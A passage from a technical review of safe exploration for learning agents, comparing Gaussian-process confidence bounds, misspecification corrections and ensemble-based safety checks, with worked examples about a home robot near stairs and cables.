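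*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) takes another approach to the same problem. It uses superconvergence, the unusually fast improvement of kernel interpolation for functions that are smoother than the kernel requires. The designer would therefore need a reason to believe the safety function has this extra smoothness.

### Allowing for an unknown length scale

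Designers usually choose the length scale that best explains the data. With little data, long and short length scales can fit about equally well, and choosing one that is too long makes the intervals too narrow. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, instead find a range of length scales, from ϑ′ to ϑ″, that has a high posterior probability. They calculate the standard deviation with the shortest length scale in the range, which makes uncertainty grow fastest away from the data. They then multiply it by

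√(ϑ″/ϑ′) · (β₀ + 2‖y‖/σₙ)

Here β₀ is the largest multiplier that any single length scale in the range requires, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. With several inputs, the ratio ϑ″/ϑ′ becomes a product of ratios, one per input.

This multiplier can be as large as about 2 × (2 + 63) = 130, for example with length scales from 0.5 to 2, β₀ = 2, ten measurements of size 1 and σₙ = 0.1. Capone and colleagues note that the second term can be smaller if changing the length scale barely changes the predictions. Even so, they considered the theoretical values impractical and set the scaling factor to 2 by hand in their experiments.

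Those experiments therefore test the choice of the shortest plausible length scale, but not the theorem. With 850 training points from a robot arm, ordinary Gaussian-process intervals missed 98% of the test values. A method that averages over length scales missed 76%, and Capone and colleagues' method missed 8%. With 450 training points from Boston house prices, their method still missed 35%, compared with 48% for ordinary intervals. Some misses may be due to noise in the test values, but a designer could not base a safety guarantee on such a rate.

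The theorem also assumes that the true function is drawn from a Gaussian process whose length scale is drawn from a known prior. SafeOpt's guarantee instead applies to a fixed function with a bounded norm, and Capone and colleagues say that their method has no direct counterpart for that setting.

*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) proposes an algorithm closer to the exact check. It keeps a finite list of candidate models, eliminates those that the observations contradict, and recommends a design that is robust across the rest. The algorithm's average shortfall in performance provably tends to zero, but this does not imply that every design it tests is safe.

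### Widening the interval for a wrong model

A designer may believe that a model is nearly right without believing that it is exact. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true function differs by at most ε at every point from some function with norm at most B. After t measurements, they replace the multiplier β with

β + ε√t / √λ

The extra term grows with t because the model's error, unlike noise, doesn't average out. The resulting interval covers the nearby function in the class. To cover the true safety function, a designer must add another ε on each side.

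If ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the multiplier rises by 1 after 100 measurements and by 10 after 10,000. When the robot measures the same action repeatedly, the standard deviation shrinks at about the same rate as this increase grows, so their product stays near 0.1. Adding the other ε brings the total to about 0.2, so an action with an estimated margin below that stays unresolved however often the robot measures it.

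*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) reduces this increase in the multiplier by dividing the inputs into regions and counting only the measurements within each region. If 100 of 10,000 measurements fall in a region, the multiplier there rises by 1 instead of 10.

The designer still has to know ε, B and the kernel. Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that doesn't need ε, but its ordinary intervals may be invalid. They prove that it may eliminate the best action but always keeps a nearly optimal one. A nearly optimal action is good enough for earning reward, but an agent that relied on the same intervals for safety could take an unsafe action.

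### Learning from related tasks and relaxing the noise assumption

Data from earlier tasks can also help a designer choose a kernel. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig, Rupenyan and Krause, 2022; cited in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, 2024) proposes learning priors this way. For example, a manufacturer could use data from robots in 19 homes to set up the robot for a twentieth. If all 20 homes are a random sample from the same population, the chance that the new home has the sharpest hazard of all is at most 5%. This reasoning fails if the new home differs systematically from the others, perhaps because it is the only one with a staircase.

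Other recent methods relax the assumption about noise but keep a strong assumption about the function. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers several kinds of noise in one theory but assumes a known RKHS norm. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) also assumes a known bound on the norm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives new intervals for non-Gaussian noise and tests them on a simulated safe-control problem.

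### Why no method can avoid an assumption

Statisticians have proved that, in general, no method can produce narrow intervals for smooth functions and wide ones for rough functions unless the function's smoothness is specified in advance.

The difficulty appears even without noise. Imagine that the robot drives down a 10-meter hallway at constant speed, and the owner measures its safety margin every half meter. All 21 measurements equal exactly 1. One function that fits is flat, with a margin of 1 everywhere. Another is the same except for a narrow spike of danger around a cable at 2.25 meters:

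g(x) = 1 − 1.5 · max(0, 1 − |x − 2.25| / 0.2)

The spike extends from 2.05 to 2.45 meters, between the measurements at 2 and 2.5, and the margin at the cable is −0.5. The functions with and without the spike produce identical data, so any method must return the same interval for both. If the interval at 2.25 meters is narrow around 1, it excludes the true margin when the cable is there. If it includes −0.5, it is wide even when the hallway is safe.

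If the margin changes by at most 4 per meter, it cannot fall below zero at the midpoint between two measurements, which is 0.25 meters from each. This slope limit rules out the spike, which has a slope of 7.5. But the owner cannot tell from the 21 measurements whether the limit is valid. Measuring every quarter meter would reveal this cable, though it could still miss a narrow enough cable elsewhere.

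Low proved a result of this kind in 1997 for confidence intervals around a probability density at a single point. Genovese and Wasserman, in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, extended it to regression with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A confidence band is a set of intervals, one for each of n measured points, and its width is that of its widest interval. Suppose a band contains the true values at all n points with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the function is, with α below 1/2. Genovese and Wasserman prove that, for every function and every c between 0 and 1/2 − α,

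expected width ≥ (1 − 2α − 2c) · σ · √(ln(n c²))

The bound applies even when the true function is flat. With α = 0.05, c = 0.1, σ = 1 and 10,000 measurements, the expected width is at least 1.5. A designer who knew the function was flat could average all the measurements and get an interval about 0.04 wide. With a million measurements at a million points, the lower bound rises to 2.1, because there are more points where the function could have an undetected spike.

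The proof compares the flat function with n alternatives, each with a spike at one point. When the spikes have height σ√(ln(n c²)), data from an alternative chosen at random look almost the same as data from the flat function. A valid band has to contain the spiked functions too, so it must usually be at least as wide as the spike is high.

If the designer knows a slope limit L, the necessary width does shrink with more data, roughly as

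(L σ² ln n / n)^(1/3)

But this width depends on the assumed L, not on how smooth the function actually is. Making L eight times larger roughly doubles the width, even if the true function is flat. Genovese and Wasserman show that a band of fixed width does about as well as one whose width depends on the data.

The result has exceptions, but they require further assumptions or a weaker guarantee. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) proves that a band can adapt if the possible rough functions are far enough from all the smooth ones and the designer knows a bound on the functions' size. The first condition excludes functions that are smooth apart from a tiny spike. Genovese and Wasserman themselves propose a band that may cover a simplified version of the function instead of the function itself. The simplified version leaves out isolated spikes that are hard to detect, which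 may be acceptable when describing a general trend but would leave out the cable in the hallway example.

### What can a designer defend?

The most convincing option is a bound that follows from known facts about the system. Suppose the robot's top speed is 1 meter per second and its brakes slow it by at least 2 meters per second every second. Its stopping distance at speed v is then at most v²/4 meters, which rises by at most 0.5 meters for each additional meter per second of speed. If the safety margin is the distance to the stairs minus this stopping distance, an engineer can verify the slope limit for speed. A cable could lie anywhere, so for that hazard the designer would need a known minimum cable width and sensors fine enough to detect it.

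If the designer has only a rough model, a wider interval with a stated ε is more transparent than a hand-set β because other people can examine the assumed error. However, the wider interval leaves actions with small margins in dispute. A designer who can't justify ε or B may have to accept a guarantee that depends on a prior, such as Tokmak and colleagues' 89%. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) gives a safety theorem for each iteration, so a designer who uses it for a long run must also consider how the risk accumulates.

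A hand-set β may still be useful when a failure does little harm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that such heuristics often invalidate the theoretical guarantees but can still produce "cautious" behavior. A robot that sometimes bumps into a soft chair could reasonably use β = 2. Fiedler and colleagues' worst case, in which 29% of runs were unsafe, is a strong reason not to do the same for a robot that works near a staircase.

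## How does an ensemble decide which actions are safe, and how many members does it need?

An ensemble provides an interval without the multiplier that a rigorous interval needs, which designers can rarely justify. The designer trains m models, called members, on the same labels. The lowest and highest safety values they predict for an action are the limits of its interval, so the check accepts the action if every member classifies it as safe. This rule works with any kind of model, and checking an action takes only m predictions.

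### A committee that gives permission

The rule comes from query by committee, an active-learning method that Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. Their learner draws a few functions at random from the version space and requests a label when these functions disagree. In the hallway, thresholds from 3 to 8 are consistent with the labels. Suppose the learner draws a committee of two thresholds uniformly from that range. Each is below 4.5 with probability 0.3, so the two disagree about speed 4.5 with probability 2 · 0.3 · 0.7, or 42%. If they agree, the learner skips a useful label, but it keeps drawing new committees, and the chance that five in a row all agree is about 7%.

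A safety check relies on the committee's agreement, so redrawing the committee does harm. Each of the two members classifies speed 4.5 as safe with probability 0.7, so the chance that both do is 0.7², or 49%. If the robot draws five committees from the same version space, the chance that at least one of them agrees that 4.5 is safe is about 97%.

### What makes the members differ

Members that agree everywhere are no better than a single model, so designers add randomness to the training. The simplest way is to start each network from different random weights. Many settings of the weights fit the labels, and training may end at different ones. But the trained networks may still agree on unlabelled actions. If training favors the boundary farthest from both labels, every threshold in the hallway ends up near 5.5, whatever the initial weights.

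Bootstrapping trains each member on a data set drawn at random from the labels with replacement. With many labels, each member's data set omits about 37% of them. With only the two hallway labels, a quarter of the members are trained only on "speed 3 is safe" and another quarter only on "speed 8 is unsafe". A member may contradict a label missing from its data set, so it may lie outside the version space. A member with threshold 2 classifies speed 2.5 as unsafe, which at most makes the owner provide an extra label. The more serious error is a threshold of 9, because that member can never block a speed that the others would wrongly clear. Bootstrapping also has little effect in places without labels, because the resampled data sets have no labels there either.

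Randomized priors address this gap. In the version Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018, each member is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training adjusts the second network until the sum fits the data. Near the data, the trainable part cancels most of the random part. Elsewhere the data don't constrain the sum, so the members keep their random differences.

For linear models, the effect can be calculated exactly. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) studies an ensemble fitted to numerical measurements. Each member adds its own random noise to every measurement and is pulled towards its own random weight vector instead of towards zero. If the data are fixed in advance, the members' predictions for an action x are normally distributed around the ordinary estimate, with the same standard deviation σ(x) as Gaussian-process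 regression with a linear kernel. With λ = 1, ten measurements of one action reduce its spread to 0.30, while an action with unrelated features keeps a spread of 1.

Without the random vectors, the added noise affects only the directions that the data cover, and all members predict exactly zero for the action with unrelated features. Since the check clears any action whose lowest value is at least zero, it would clear this one even though the ensemble has no information about it.

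### What agreement leaves out

An ensemble whose members all fit the labels is a finite subset of the version space, so its members' lowest value can overestimate the minimum over the whole space but never underestimate it. Adding a member either lowers this value or leaves it unchanged, but the range of the members' values doesn't show how far the lowest one is from that minimum.

Suppose the hallway ensemble's thresholds are drawn independently and uniformly between 3 and 8. Each member then classifies speed 4.5 as safe with probability 0.7. The probability that all members do so is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, with five members and 0.00002 with thirty. If 4.5 is unsafe, going from five members to thirty almost eliminates this error. But if training puts every threshold near 5.5, every member will classify 4.5 as safe, however many there are. A designer could easily mistake this narrow range of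 thresholds for precise knowledge.

Even the well-spread ensemble can approve an unsafe speed when the robot goes as fast as the ensemble allows. That top speed equals the lowest threshold in the ensemble, so it is unsafe if the true threshold is lower still. If the true threshold also came from the uniform distribution, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 thresholds, so it would be the lowest with probability 1/(m + 1). That risk is 17% for five members and 3% for thirty, and reducing it to 1% would take 99 members.

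A real hallway has one fixed threshold, however. If it is 3.01, thirty random members all lie above it with probability 94%, so the robot will almost certainly drive too fast. It won't exceed the limit by much, since the lowest of thirty thresholds is about 3.16 on average. A safety margin can cover such a small excess. Suppose the check clears a speed only if it is at least 0.1 below every member's threshold. The robot is then safe if at least one member lies within 0.1 of the truth. Each member does so with a probability of at least 2%, wherever the truth lies between 3 and 8, so 149 members are enough for 95% confidence:

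1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

### How many random functions are enough?

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, prove a theorem that extends this calculation to a whole class of functions. They use it to predict how a partly unknown system will move, but it applies to any unknown function g⋆ with a known bound B on its RKHS norm. The ensemble consists of N functions drawn independently from a Gaussian process that has been updated on the data. The theorem gives a value of N for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one sampled function is within ε of g⋆ at every point. The proof has four steps:

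1. **Small-ball probability.** Before any data arrive, a random function g from the Gaussian process stays within ε of zero everywhere with some small probability, written e^(−φ(ε)). The exponent φ(ε) grows as the tolerance shrinks.
2. **Conditioning on data.** Data make the random functions more concentrated. After the update, a sampled function therefore stays within ε of the updated mean μ with at least the same probability.
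3. **Shift to the true function.** The sample has to be near g⋆, not near μ. Moving the center of the ball by h = g⋆ − μ reduces the probability by a factor of no less than e^(−‖h‖²/2), where the norm is that of the updated kernel. The data and B together give an upper limit C on ‖h‖²/2, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
4. **Independence.** Each sample therefore succeeds with probability at least p = e^(−(C + φ(ε))). All N fail with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ, and N must be large enough to make this at most δ/2.

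Solving the last condition for N gives

N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − e^(−(C + φ(ε))))

For example, a standard normal variable falls within 0.1 of zero with probability 8.0%. To bound the probability that it falls within 0.1 of 2, we multiply by the shift factor e^(−2), which gives a lower bound of 1.08%. The exact probability is 1.09%.

The required number of samples depends mostly on the exponent C + φ(ε). For δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

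| Exponent C + φ(ε) | Guaranteed chance that one sample is close | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 52% | 5 |
| 2.15 | 12% | 30 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 546 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | about 81,000 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | about 1.8 billion |

Thirty samples are enough only when the exponent is below about 2.2. Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra samples. At an exponent of 5, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number needed from 546 to 1,125.

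A smaller tolerance ε can require many more samples. For a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the Gaussian kernel does, the known upper bound on φ(ε) grows as (1/ε)^(d/ν), where d is the number of inputs and ν measures smoothness. With d = ν = 2, halving ε doubles this bound. If φ makes up nearly all of an exponent of 5, the requirement can rise from 546 samples to about 81,000. For the Gaussian kernel, the bound grows more slowly, as (log(1/ε))^(d+1). With two inputs, going from ε = 0.01 to 0.005 multiplies it by about 1.5 and would raise the same requirement to roughly 7,000. If the unknown function has several outputs, their exponents add up, so three outputs with an exponent of 5 each require about 12 million samples.

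Noisy data can also make C large. One of its terms is β²/2 times the sum of σ² over the measured points, divided by the noise variance, where β is the multiplier of the Gaussian-process interval. After ten measurements of one action with λ = 1, that sum is about 0.9. If β is 5.2, as in the earlier example, the term adds about 12 to the exponent, and that alone requires about 600,000 samples.

Prajapat and colleagues find that 70 samples are enough for a simulated pendulum with ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.001, which corresponds to an exponent of only about 2.4. The problem is easy, with two inputs, 36 data points on a regular grid and almost no noise. For a simulated car with three unknown outputs, they compare 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples, and the larger ensembles allow a smaller ε. In both cases they estimated the small-ball probability by counting how many random functions fell close to the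 mean, so the stated number of samples depends on an estimate.

To use the theorem for a learned safety function, a designer would clear an action only if every sampled function has a value of at least ε for that action. The sampled function close to g⋆ differs from it by less than ε, so the true value is positive. Safety requires less than closeness at every point, because one function with a value below ε is enough to reject an unsafe action, even if that function is badly wrong elsewhere. Different functions can also reject different unsafe actions. This is one reason far fewer samples than the theorem requires may work in practice.

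### A version for SABRE's labels

The theorem can also be combined with SABRE's exact yes-or-no labels, although neither paper does this. As in the exact kernel check, assume that some function g⋆ has the correct signs, a margin of at least 1 everywhere and a norm of at most M. Suppose the designer draws N functions from the Gaussian process before collecting any labels. Any function that stays within 1 of g⋆ everywhere has the same signs as g⋆, so it is an exactly correct safety function. Each draw produces such a function with probability at least e^(−(M²/2 + φ(1))), so if N is large enough, the sample contains at least one with probability at least 1 − δ.

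The agent can then treat the N sampled functions as its function class and run the exact check by going through them one by one. Because the designer drew the functions before the agent had any data, the agent's later decisions cannot bias the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample contains a correct function, in which case realizability holds and so does SABRE's safety guarantee.

The obstacle is the number of functions required. With M = 2 and φ(1) = 8, the exponent is 10, and 95% confidence requires about 66,000 functions, which is a heavy but conceivable computation. With M = 10, the term M²/2 alone is 50, and the required number exceeds 10²². Sampling therefore replaces the quadratic program of the exact kernel check with a much larger computation and gives a weaker guarantee. Sampling would be useful in problems where no such program is available, but nobody has a comparable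 bound on the number of samples for those problems.

### From one close sample to a safe policy

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a complete learning algorithm, SBSRL, on this theorem. Their agent does not know the dynamics f⋆, the function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each step has a cost, and the expected total cost of every policy the agent runs must stay below a fixed limit, even during training. Ideally, the agent would check each policy against the worst dynamics that the data allow, but this is another intractable search. SBSRL checks it against a finite sample instead:

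1. **Prior samples.** Before training, the algorithm draws enough functions from the Gaussian process that, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of them is within ε of f⋆ in every coordinate of the state.
2. **Truncation.** After each episode, it computes new confidence intervals and moves any sampled value outside them to the nearest endpoint. The intersection of all intervals so far limits each sample.
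3. **Tightening.** It lowers the cost limit by an amount Δ to allow for the remaining difference between the close sample and the truth.
4. **Joint enforcement.** It permits a policy only if the policy's expected cost meets the lowered limit under every sampled function.

If the intervals are valid, the close sample stays close after truncation. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.9. A sampled value of 1.6 becomes 0.9, which is nearer to the true value, and a sampled value of 0.45 does not change. The policy's expected cost is at most the limit minus Δ under the close sample, and at most Δ higher under the true dynamics, so it stays within the limit. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this holds for every episode and for the final policy. One δ bounds the chance that no sample is close, and the other bounds the chance that an interval is wrong.

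If the ensemble is sampled before any data arrive, the exponent for a state with q coordinates simplifies to q · (B²/2 + φ(ε)), where B bounds the norm of the difference between f⋆ and the designer's initial model. With four coordinates and δ = 0.05, thirty samples satisfy the theorem only if B²/2 + φ(ε) is below about 0.59. Vignola and colleagues use thirty samples in their Gaussian-process experiments, but they chose this number to match the amount of computation in an earlier method. They describe the theoretical number as a conservative worst case.

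The tightening is demanding too. If c is the largest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the random noise in the dynamics, then

Δ = ε · √q · H² · c / σ_w

The factor H² arises because an error in the predicted state at each of the H steps can change the expected remaining cost, which is at most H · c. Noise in the dynamics reduces this effect because it blurs small differences between predicted states. With H = 100, q = 4, c = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, a tolerance of ε = 0.001 gives Δ = 200, although the total cost can never exceed 100. Reducing Δ to 5 would require ε = 0.000025, which would make φ(ε) much larger. Vignola and colleagues therefore do not derive the tightening from the formula in their experiments.

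Like SABRE, SBSRL needs a safe starting point. At least one policy must stay below the cost limit by a known margin under all dynamics the initial assumptions allow, and Δ must be smaller than that margin. To keep learning, SBSRL also requires each new policy to visit states and actions where the model is sufficiently uncertain. When no permitted policy can do so, exploration stops. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes, and that the final policy is close to the best one the agent could reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

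Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem limits only the expected total cost and cannot guarantee a run without unsafe actions. Suppose each unsafe action costs 1 and the limit is 0.05 per episode. Over 7,000 episodes, the length of SABRE's experiment, the agent could take 350 unsafe actions on average without violating the constraint. The limit can't be set to zero, because costs are never negative and the starting policy has to stay below the limit by a positive margin.

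### Which steps fail for trained networks?

Vignola and colleagues also replace the Gaussian-process (GP) samples with five neural networks. They call this a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". Enforcing the constraint under every ensemble member carries over to networks, but most of the other steps do not.

Networks trained on the same data with separate random seeds are independent once the data are given. The main problem is that the proof also needs a lower limit p on the chance that a single member is close to the truth. The small-ball and shift steps provide this limit for a Gaussian process, but nobody has a comparable one for ordinary network training, where p may be zero. For example, if training always puts the hallway threshold near 5.5 and the true threshold is 4, then p is zero and (1 − p)ᴺ stays at 1 however many networks the designer adds.

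Truncation requires intervals that contain the truth, and these are not available for general networks either. The ensemble's own range cannot replace them. If most thresholds lie between 5.4 and 5.6 and one member has the correct value of 4, moving it into that range would remove the only member that classifies speed 4.5 as unsafe. The designer also cannot calculate the tightening, because nobody knows how close the best member is to the truth. SBSRL's network version adds further approximations by estimating costs with learned models and enforcing the limits by numerical optimization.

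Vignola and colleagues show that a designer can, in theory, account for retraining by drawing new Gaussian-process samples in every episode and dividing δ among the episodes, with a smaller share for each later one. If δ = 0.05 and is divided as in their example, the hundredth episode's share is about 0.000003. This makes the logarithm in the formula about four times larger, so the episode needs about four times as many samples if the exponent stays the same. The calculation does not help with networks, because it too requires a known p.

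### Ensembles built to find reward

A large body of theory on ensembles concerns reward rather than safety. In ensemble sampling, which Lu and Van Roy introduced in 2017, the agent picks one member at random in each round and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that member. Researchers analyze it mainly for linear bandits, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which each action's average reward is a weighted sum of d features and actions do not change the state.

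The first proof for ensemble sampling in linear bandits was wrong, and a later one needed more members than rounds. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) gave the first useful guarantee, with a number of members proportional to d · log T for d dimensions and T rounds. In 2026, Janz and colleagues improved the bound on lost reward from about d^(5/2)·√T to d^(3/2)·√T, with the number of members still on the order of d · log T. The new bound matches the known one for Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a fresh random model in each round.

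These results describe how the number of members grows, and the constants are large. The 2026 theorem requires 2,000 · d · log(T/δ) members, which is about 244,000 for ten features, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduces the growth to d · log d + d · log log T by drawing new random perturbations whenever the data have changed substantially. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 to 100 million rounds with ten features doubles the first requirement but raises the second by only about 15%. In a safety check, new perturbations could make the members disagree again about an action already judged safe, so the agent would also have to intersect the old and new ranges.

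An ensemble must meet different requirements for reward and for safety. For the agent to find reward, the randomly chosen member must be optimistic with at least some constant probability, where optimistic means that it overestimates the value of the best action. If it is too pessimistic in nine rounds out of ten, the agent learns more slowly. For the agent to stay safe, at least one member in every round must be pessimistic about each unsafe action the agent might take. If the true threshold in the hallway is 3.2 and the members' thresholds are 4, 5 and 7, every member is optimistic. This suits exploration, but every member also rates the unsafe speed of 3.5 as safe.

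The 2026 proof nevertheless implies that the ensemble rule would be safe for linear functions with numerical measurements. It shows that, with high probability, at least a tenth of the members lie above the upper confidence limit in every direction and in every round. Applied to the opposite direction, the same result puts at least a tenth of them below the lower confidence limit, so for every action some member predicts no more than the true value. Janz and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it has little practical use. Their proof multiplies the members' spread by 40β, so the lowest of 244,000 members lies roughly 180 times as far below the estimate as the ordinary confidence limit does. Proving an action safe would take some 30,000 times as many measurements as with the interval formula, which is available for linear functions anyway.

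Without that inflation, the range is too narrow. If the members are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of five is on average 1.16σ below the mean, and the lowest of thirty is 2.04σ below it. The ensemble would need about 30 million members to have a 95% chance that at least one is at least 5.2σ below the mean at a single action. Janz and colleagues note that the benefit of taking the most extreme of m members grows at best as √log m. They advise keeping the ensemble small and increasing the noise instead, since extra noise requires no extra computation.

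An ensemble can also be too small. Janz and colleagues prove that with d/2 members or fewer, the agent can fail permanently. When the possible actions fill a ball, every action it takes is a combination of the members' initial random vectors, and those vectors cannot cover all d directions. For some reward functions, the agent then has at least a 50% chance of losing a quarter or more of the best possible reward in every round. A safety check can fail for the same reason. Suppose a linear ensemble has 20 features and 10 members, and the data cover 8 directions. In at least two of the remaining directions, every member predicts zero. If a cable on the floor changes the features only in those directions, all ten members give the same predictions with and without the cable.

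A designer can also use the ensemble to estimate σ and multiply the estimate by β, instead of using the lowest member's prediction. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do something similar for reward in *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration*. They train an ensemble to predict random noise from a network's features, and use its predictions to approximate the confidence width of a linear model without the large matrix that the exact formula requires. They prove a bound on lost reward for linear bandits and use a practical variant to explore Atari games.

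For safety, the estimated width must not be too small for any action. With linear functions, normally distributed members and data fixed in advance, the estimate in the worst direction is roughly 1 − √(d/m) times the true σ, where d is the number of features and m is the number of members. With ten features and thirty members, the estimate is about 42% of σ, so the designer would have to multiply β by about 2.4 to compensate. With 1,000 members, it is 90%. An ensemble used to estimate σ can have far fewer members than one whose raw range has to reach the confidence limit, but the designer still needs a valid β.

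## How have ensemble checks performed in experiments?

Most published experiments with ensembles use between five and thirty members, far fewer than the theorem on sampled functions usually requires. Most also test a weaker kind of safety than SABRE's, one that limits total cost but still permits some unsafe actions. Researchers usually repeat each experiment with several random seeds, which change the networks' starting weights and other random parts of training.

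### Thirty sampled models

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL, which enforces its cost limit under every sampled model, on two simulated tasks: swinging a hanging pendulum upright without spinning it too fast, and swinging up a pole attached to a cart while keeping the cart near the middle of its track. With thirty models drawn from a Gaussian process and five seeds per task, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned close to the best possible reward. A baseline that enforced the limit only under the Gaussian process's mean prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks.

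*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result with an algorithm that first explores where its model is most uncertain and then pursues reward. Over ten episodes on the pendulum and the cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost, while a version that planned with the mean prediction was unsafe. But ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the versions that ignored uncertainty.

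Both comparisons support checking a policy against many plausible models instead of one average model. But SBSRL's experiments differ from its theorem in how they sample functions, as well as in the number of samples. The theorem requires one sampled function that stays close to the truth throughout an episode, but the main experiments draw a new prediction at each simulated step, so no single function describes the whole episode.

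This matters because errors drawn independently at each step tend to cancel, whereas a real model error often has the same direction every time. If a slippery floor carries a robot 1 centimeter too far on each step, the robot is 100 centimeters off after 100 steps. If each error is randomly 1 centimeter forward or backward, the robot is typically only about 10 centimeters off. The planner also subtracts a penalty from the reward when a policy exceeds the limit, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

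Vignola and colleagues therefore compared three sampling methods, using the same planner and thirty samples for each. The first draws whole functions before any data arrive, as the theorem describes. The second draws new functions from the updated model in every episode, and the third is the step-by-step method of the main experiments. Only the second exceeded the limit, and only in the cart task. Its largest excess averaged 0.025 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.057. These figures are consistent with one run exceeding the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13 and the other four staying within it. One violation in so few runs is too little evidence to rank the methods.

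### Five neural networks

Vignola and colleagues tested the five-network version of SBSRL, which their theorems do not cover, in five harder simulated environments, including a walking humanoid, a four-legged robot and a race car. For each environment, they trained five starting models on one set of recorded data, then ran further learning from each model with five random seeds. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout all 25 runs in every environment.

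One baseline, a standard learning method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), also trains an ensemble of networks but doesn't use the agreement rule. At each simulated step, it picks one member at random and follows that member's prediction. MBPO exceeded the cost limit in some of the tasks. An ensemble therefore gives little protection if the agent doesn't have to satisfy the limit under all its members.

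Adding networks to the ensemble had a modest effect. In the cart task, with 25 seeds for each ensemble size, five networks were enough to keep the agent within the limit. With larger ensembles, the agent stayed further below the limit and earned slightly less reward, as expected when a policy has to satisfy more models.

Vignola and colleagues also tested the network version on a real remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tires. The motors and motion-tracking system have delays that make the latest measurement a poor guide by itself, so the networks received 45 numbers describing recent measurements and commands. The networks first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but mediocre policy. In three runs of 75 episodes each, the car then improved on that policy and stayed within its limit on safety penalties,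 while a version that used only the average prediction incurred higher penalties.

The race car experiment measured the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and its safety budget of 15 deliberately allowed light contact with the tires. An owner who considers any contact unsafe would have counted violations in runs that this experiment could count as safe.

### Penalizing disagreement

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the ensemble's spread as a penalty. Its algorithm, SOOPER, has a cautious fallback policy and a fixed cost budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy, and a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty along the way. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback policy takes over.

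Suppose the budget is 15, the agent has already spent 6, and the predicted future cost is 5. With an uncertainty penalty of 3, the total is 14 and the agent may proceed. In a less familiar place, the penalty might be 5, which raises the total to 16, so the fallback policy acts instead. (This leaves out the discount that SOOPER applies to later costs.)

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget with high probability if the model's confidence intervals are valid and the penalty has the weight

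C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √q) · β / σ_w

Here C̄ is at least the largest cost per step, γ is the discount factor, q is the number of state coordinates, β is the multiplier of the confidence interval and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, q = 4, β = 5.2 and σ_w = 0.1, the weight is about 15,000, so a predicted standard deviation of 0.001 at a single step would use up an entire budget of 15. In practice, Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation across an ensemble of neural networks and treat the weight as an adjustable setting. They have no proof that this standard deviation is large enough.

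The tests of SOOPER included five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy. Some tasks changed a robot's proportions or the strength of its motors. In the race-car task, the fallback policy came from a simulator that ignored the interaction between tires and ground. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget in all five tasks, each run with five seeds. It also stayed within the budget under random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum command, and on the real race car, where it roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward over five runs.

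Much of SOOPER's safety comes from its fallback policy, which Wendl and colleagues trained to be safe under many variations of the dynamics. They note that SOOPER tolerates the disturbances as long as this policy is conservative enough. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they varied its weight in the cart task. Larger weights made the agent stay within the limit more reliably but slightly reduced its reward.

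Their simulated results also average the cost over 128 trajectories. If 127 trajectories each had a cost of 10 and one had a cost of 500, the average would still be under a budget of 15.

When ActSafe was extended to robots that steer by camera images, As and colleagues used a similar penalty. Their theorem assumes that the set of plausible models contains the true dynamics. In the image version, that set consists only of the ensemble's members, so the assumption would hold only if one network were exactly right. The agent also first collected data for 200,000 steps with no safety requirement, because a network with random initial weights gives no useful warning. In three navigation tasks with ten seeds each, ActSafe then had far fewer violations than the baselines, but it still had some.

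### Certification by every network

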